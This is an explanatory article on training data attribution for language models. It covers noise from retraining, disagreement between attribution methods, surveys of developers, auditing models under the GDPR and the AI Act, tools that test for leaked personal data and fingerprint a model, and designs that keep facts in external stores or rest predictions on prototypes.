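The covariance is computed over weights w near the trained model. This avoids inverting the Hessian, which usually has no inverse for neural networks. The scores predicted the results of retraining about as well as the best influence-function methods. "Bayesian" has a narrower meaning here than in the 2023 paper, because the distribution covers weights near one model rather than the results of separate runs. The user has to choose how far the weights may move. Kreer and colleagues say they lack a rigorous way to make that choice, although it partly determines what the score means.

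Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, consider the many models that training could produce. They argue that researchers should study this randomness itself, and define an example's influence as how removing it changes the whole distribution of outputs. This can reveal effects that don't show up in the mean. In a small artificial task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, but removing a different point made the predictions vary far more between runs.

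The same paper gives influence functions a better foundation. The classical derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point, which is false for neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead followed the training run step by step and calculated how the final weights would respond if one example counted slightly less. They proved that this response approaches the influence-function formula as training settles into any low point, apart from a component along directions in which the loss is flat. The proof applies only if training continues long enough, with steps that shrink suitably. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, call full convergence unrealistic in practice.

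Mlodozeniec and colleagues also respond to the poor match between estimates and retraining, writing that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy." Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of results after retraining, so a few runs are not enough to tell whether a method predicted the change correctly. They show that common methods can approximate this distribution, but for a single example, a method that predicted no change would also come close. Noise probably explains part of the mismatch that Nguyen and colleagues found, but the weak agreement on low-noise pairs suggests that it does not explain everything.

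### Separating noise from error

Researchers can now estimate how much of a mismatch comes from noise, at least when they remove many examples at once. A standard test retrains a model on random subsets of the data and measures how well an attribution method predicted the results. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, showed how training randomness reduces the measured correlation:

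measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of data. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, λ was typically 3.43, so even a perfect method would show a correlation of only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For two small language models, λ was 0.19 and 0.39, so a perfect method would score 0.92 and 0.85 with one run per subset. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it.

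These results are more encouraging for attribution in general than the 2023 experiments, but they do not show that attribution to single examples is reliable. Removing a large random part of the dataset changes a model much more than removing one image, so λ for one image should be far higher.

Pooling examples helps for the same reason. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) considered the scores of individual documents too noisy to show which parts of a language model's training data support which abilities. They sorted about 5.7 million web documents into 576 groups by topic and format and averaged the scores within each group. Developers also tend to prefer working with groups. As a check, they made the model "unlearn" topics with high scores, such as literature for a test of social reasoning. This lowered results on the matching test more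 than unlearning randomly chosen documents did. Matlin and colleagues call the evidence partial, and it supports a claim about literature in general, not about any particular book.

Broad patterns of influence also seem to hold when the random seed changes. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared how much different domains of data contributed across repeated training runs. The patterns were broadly stable except in one run where learning failed. The order of the data may have mattered somewhat more than the starting weights, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found the reverse for single images.

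### What a stable score measures

Averaging removes random noise, but not a systematic error that all the scores share. Oh returned to the subject at KAIST with a paper about one possible error of this kind. Many attribution methods for language models rely on gradient similarity, and some researchers take similar gradients as a sign that two examples exercise the same skill. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, tested this interpretation by rewriting questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured text, so that they could compare datasets that shared only a task or only a format.

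Gradients were more similar between different tasks in the same format than between examples of the same task in different classes of format. On a scale where 1 means the gradients point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated, the first comparison scored about 0.4 after a correction for noise, and the second scored about 0. The pattern held for eight models from four families. Kim and colleagues then examined the examples that LESS, a published method, had selected to prepare a model for a multiple-choice test. Examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the full pool.

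The scores may still be right about cause and effect. Training on multiple-choice questions may help a model with multiple-choice tests, and Kim and colleagues accept that matching the format often improves results. They did not retrain any models to check this. Their evidence challenges how people interpret the scores, since a high score may mean that an example taught the model to answer with a letter, not that it taught the relevant fact. They tested only English question-answering examples of the sort that developers use for fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to the documents from which a model first learns.

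The results also depend on the attribution method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on fine-tuned versions of seven language models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Rankings from different types of method agreed poorly, and those based on gradients and on similarity in meaning were almost uncorrelated. The pattern was similar across models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one experiment. The comparison did not involve retraining, so it cannot show which ranking is most accurate.

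More computing power alone will not settle that question. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compressed gradients enough to score 3.8 million training examples for a model with 70 billion parameters, but their comparisons with retrained models used GPT-2 small, which has 124 million. Checking a single-example score on the larger model would require many more training runs and far more computation. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports the desired claim about the data.

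## What would attribution have to offer to support accountability?

In the introduction to their 2023 paper on noisy attribution scores, Nguyen, Oh and colleagues suggest a use for attribution beyond fixing errors: people affected by a decision might be able to contest it if it rests on noisy or poor training data. This use bears directly on accountability, but the paper gives it only one sentence and does not test it. Oh does not judge whether attribution can establish legal responsibility in any of the papers discussed here.

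Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can already demand human intervention and challenge automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, as *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) explains. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the applicant blames wrongly labelled records in the training data. The applicant would have to find the records, show that they are wrong, and show that the bank would have approved the loan without them. An attribution score doesn't settle the last point, because it measures a change in the loss, not in the decision. If correcting the records lowers the predicted risk of default from 75% to 70%, the score may be high compared with others, but the bank will probably still reject the loan.

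### What developers asked for

Oh's group has asked potential users what they would want from attribution. For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues interviewed ten people from their own networks who worked in fields the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, such as health care and employment. Six built models and four used them. None of the ten knew of training data attribution.

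The four users had little time for explanations. A doctor called looking into the training data a "luxury" and thought going back and forth with an explanation tool was "absolutely unrealistic". The doctor also found heat maps on medical images unsatisfying, because a highlighted region of the lung doesn't show why the model diagnosed one condition and not another. The loan applicant likewise needs to know why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it.

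The developers were more interested, since they spent much of their time on data. One doubted that a single example from a large dataset would be informative and preferred to look at whole collections. Another complained that training the same model on the same data several times can give different results, the problem the group had measured in its experiments.

The team then focused on developers. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) showed 31 of them one mistake by each of two imaginary apps, one for bird recognition and one for credit scoring. For each mistake, the developers chose how many relevant training examples they wanted to see, from one to ten, and what "relevant" should mean. They could define relevance by the effect of removing an example, changing its label or giving it ten times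 the weight, and could measure that effect by the loss or by one of two probabilities.

Developers chose ten examples about 64% of the time and never chose just one. Ten was the maximum, so the survey can't show how many they would have wanted without the limit. They said a group gives a better overview and helps them check their theory of what went wrong, but has to stay small enough to manage.

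Nguyen and colleagues reported no clear preference for any action or measure, but this may understate their results for the measure. In the bird task, the percentages correspond to 18 choices for the loss, nine for the probability of the correct species and three for the probability of the species the model had named. A standard test against an even split gives a p-value of about 0.003. This would remain significant after correction for a dozen tests, yet the paper lists a corrected value of 1. The choices were more even in the credit task. Developers may want different measures for different tasks, which still supports the paper's recommendation that attribution tools be flexible.

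The team sorted the answers by the kind of attribution they called for, and the most common concern was missing data, with 26 mentions. Removing a group of examples and measuring the loss came up 11 times, and removing a single example, the classic definition of attribution, never came up. The gap is somewhat misleading, because the 26 covers every measure and the 11 covers only the loss. Across all measures, developers chose removal 23 times and extra weight 24 times. The survey had no option for collecting new data, so the team used extra weight on existing examples as a substitute.

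Missing data matters for accountability too. If a credit model misjudges self-employed applicants because its training data includes very few of them, no particular record is at fault. A method that ranks the existing records cannot identify the ones that should have been included.

However, the team surveyed people who fix models, not auditors or people contesting a decision. Developers want to improve the model in general, so an overview helps them. The loan applicant is challenging one decision, and a general pattern may not show that it was wrong. Group attribution could still help, for example if the applicant could show that a whole batch of records from one source was faulty and that the model's decision changes without it. The effect of a group is also easier to separate from training randomness than the effect of one record.

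### Who gets to see the results

Writers and publishers want attribution for other reasons. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026) describes an economy of creators, publishers, platforms, AI companies and readers whose interests often conflict. A writer who mainly wants payment might accept a blanket licence, which may not require tracing individual outputs, but one who wants recognition as an expert needs the model to name them. Wührl and colleagues conclude that no single form of attribution can satisfy everyone, and propose that the groups negotiate the goals and criteria for each use.

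This is a sensible way to decide which outputs need a source. It suits the loan applicant less well, since someone who is only the subject of a decision belongs to none of the five groups. Negotiation also favours large platforms, which, as Wührl and colleagues acknowledge, can change their terms unilaterally and refuse to negotiate even when legislators intervene.

AI developers have good reasons to run attribution on their own models but much less reason to share the results. Disclosing the training data could let competitors benefit from a developer's work in selecting it, expose the developer to claims over how it collected the data, and reveal private or licensed material. A developer could instead run attribution on request and name only the sources. But outsiders would then have to trust the developer's choice of method, and different methods can rank the same examples very differently.

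Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested whether outsiders could do the analysis themselves by training a substitute model on the same data and computing attribution scores on that. This worked well when the substitute came from the same architecture family as the real model, even if its size differed. When the researchers picked the architecture at random, the scores did not match, even if they also trained the substitute to imitate the real model's answers.

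Attribution scores from untrained models were still somewhat informative. Using untrained models saves computation, but this result suggests that the scores partly measure something that has little to do with what the deployed model learned. Zhang and colleagues also note that a common test of attribution methods cannot evaluate the scores for one specific trained model, which are the scores an auditor would usually need.

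All of this assumed that the outsider had the complete training dataset. Zhang and colleagues justify this partly by citing laws such as the EU's AI Act, but by their own account the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to supply a detailed summary of the data. An auditor can't compute scores for individual examples from a summary.

### What a model's answers give away

Outsiders can learn some things about a model without the developer's help. Oh has worked on this since his doctorate, when he co-wrote *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017). The paper examines how much a black-box model's answers reveal about its design. Oh and his colleagues trained 10,000 small networks to read handwritten digits, varying the architecture, the training procedure and the portion of the data, then trained another model to infer these properties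 from a network's responses to 100 images.

With images designed for the purpose, the method identified the 12 properties correctly 80.1% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% for guessing. It did especially well at identifying which of seven portions of the data a network had learned from (95.6%, compared with 14.3% for guessing). But these results relied on the network's scores for all ten digits. With ordinary images and only the most likely digit, the average fell to 39.5%, so a service that returns only its most likely answer may reveal much less.

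An auditor could in principle use such a method to choose the right architecture for a substitute model. But as *DREAM* (2024) points out, the method trains its comparison models on the same data as the target, so it too needs data that an outsider often lacks. Training thousands of large language models for comparison would also cost far too much.

Two later tools, both with Oh as last author, have narrower uses. *ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) lets people test whether a language model reveals their personal data. A person writes prompts that contain some of their own details and checks how likely the model is to produce the rest. The team demonstrated this on OPT-1.3B, which was trained on a public dataset. Developers can run stronger tests on their own models, with prompts tuned for the purpose.

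A positive result from *ProPILE* would give someone a concrete reason to complain to the developer, but it does not prove that the data was in the training set. According to the documentation of garak, a testing tool that now includes the method, a model may produce plausible personal data by coincidence. For example, it might construct a work email address from a name and an employer. A negative result also proves little, since a different prompt might have produced the data.

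*TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem, finding out whose model a chatbot service runs. The researchers construct a question that only the target model will answer in a particular way, then check how the service answers it. With a single question, the method recognised the target model more than 95% of the time and wrongly flagged other models less than 0.2% of the time. An auditor who checked 1,000 services, ten of which used the model, would expect to find nine or ten of them and wrongly accuse at most about two others. The method still works after minor changes to the model.

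Gubri and colleagues designed the method to check whether services comply with the licences of the models they use. It could also help establish who must answer, a part of accountability that attribution does not cover. A harmed user may know only the name of the service, and identifying the underlying model would indicate which developer to approach.

### Similar text and causes

When an auditor does have the training data, an obvious first step is to search it for similar text. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025, with Oh as joint last author) develops such a search to measure how novel a model's outputs are. Earlier measures mostly looked for shared sequences of words, so they counted a paraphrase as new. This search compares meanings, and it covers the entire training corpora of two families of small language models, SmolLM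 and SmolLM2.

They split the corpus into passages of 512 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and represent each passage as a vector, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. For each output, they retrieve the 100 closest passages. A second, more precise model then cuts the output into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens, compares each piece with those passages and keeps the highest similarity score.

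Raw similarities are hard to interpret because they depend on the length and topic of the text. The team therefore runs human-written text from outside the corpus through the same search and divides:

calibrated score = raw similarity / median similarity of the human text

A score of 1 means the output is about as close to the training data as new human writing is. If an output has a raw similarity of 0.72 and the human median is 0.60, its score is 1.2, so it is less novel than typical new human writing.

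When the models continued human documents, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Both produced less novel text when they wrote without context. The models also drew on their training data over much longer stretches than studies of exact wording had suggested. Training the models to follow instructions made their outputs more novel. On tests of mathematics and factual questions, the team counted only correct answers, because nonsense would otherwise look original.

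A close match does not prove that a document caused the output. If hundreds of pages state the same fact, removing the closest one would change almost nothing. A document can also influence an answer without resembling it, for instance by teaching the model a format. The search is more useful as evidence against an accusation of copying. If nothing in the whole corpus resembles a passage, the model probably did not reproduce it from a single document, unless the search missed something. This again requires the complete corpus, and Davydov and colleagues chose these models because their developers had published their training corpora.

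### Keeping facts outside the model

Tracing facts through a finished network is difficult, so the Scalable Trustworthy AI group proposes making models easier to trace by keeping facts in editable stores outside them. It calls this knowledge-intelligence separation and compares it to the separation of code from data in the 1960s, which it credits with making the modern software industry possible. A company can correct a customer's address without rewriting its program, and the group wants to correct a model's facts just as easily.

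The group expects this to provide "training data attribution by design", because the system could record which entry it used. The group also expects deletion to become practical, arguing that facts are currently so hard to edit inside a model that complying with the GDPR is impractical.

An external store would also avoid the problem of training randomness. An auditor can measure an entry's effect by deleting it and asking the same model the same question, without retraining.

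Some evidence suggests that facts and reasoning contribute separately. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025), ordinary models given relevant facts in the prompt beat versions with extra reasoning training but without those facts by at least 10%. The reasoning models also improved when given the facts. However, the facts came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and choosing which facts a question needs may itself require much reasoning.

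The analogy with software is imperfect because programmers decide what counts as code and what counts as data, while a language model learns general skills and facts from the same sentences. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) propose a way to separate the two. The model should learn that people are born at some time and place, but look up Napoleon's date of birth, 15 August 1769. They used a small language model to find such specific facts in Wikipedia text and put 54.6 million of them in a database. They then trained their model to query the database when a fact was required, but not to predict the fact itself.

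Their model with 382 million parameters wrote biographies in which a trusted source supported 31.9% of the factual statements, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. That is close to the 34.0% of a general model about 18 times its size, but about two-thirds of the statements still lacked support. In a standard test of forgetting, deleting entries removed the chosen facts without harming the model's other abilities.

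The database holds only short facts about named things, and Zhao and colleagues consider ordinary document retrieval better suited to longer or less structured knowledge. Deleting a fact from the database also doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten it. If the annotation missed a mention of someone's birthday, the model could have memorised it from the text in the usual way.

Attribution by design is also harder when the model has memorised facts. If an entry conflicts with the model's memory, a log can show that the model consulted the entry, but not that it used the entry in its answer. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Realistic Knowledge Conflicts*, a COLM 2024 paper from Scalable Trustworthy AI, examines such conflicts between memory and supplied documents. To check a particular answer, an auditor could change the entry and ask the question again. If the answer stays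 the same, the entry probably did not determine it.

A fact store would help a loan applicant whose income the bank had recorded wrongly. It would help much less if the model had learned from past decisions to distrust people from a certain neighbourhood, because that tendency would remain in the weights. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, try to make the weights themselves easier to trace. Their model, PRISM, bases each prediction on a few prototypes, which are vectors that training keeps close to clusters of similar passages in the data:

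ℓ = Wr + Σ aᵢWpᵢ

Here ℓ lists the model's scores for every possible next token. Each pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ is how active it is, and W converts the model's internal vectors into scores. The remainder, r, is what the prototypes do not explain.

On average, PRISM models with up to 1.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models of the same size or came within 2.5 percentage points of them. Attribution was about 500 times faster than with existing methods that used the same amount of memory. Developers could also switch off a prototype to remove an unwanted behaviour without retraining. But a prototype stands for a cluster of passages, so it does not by itself identify a particular document or author. Prototypes also explain only the last step of the prediction. The internal vector comes from the layers of an ordinary language model, where a learned prejudice could enter before any prototype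 becomes active.
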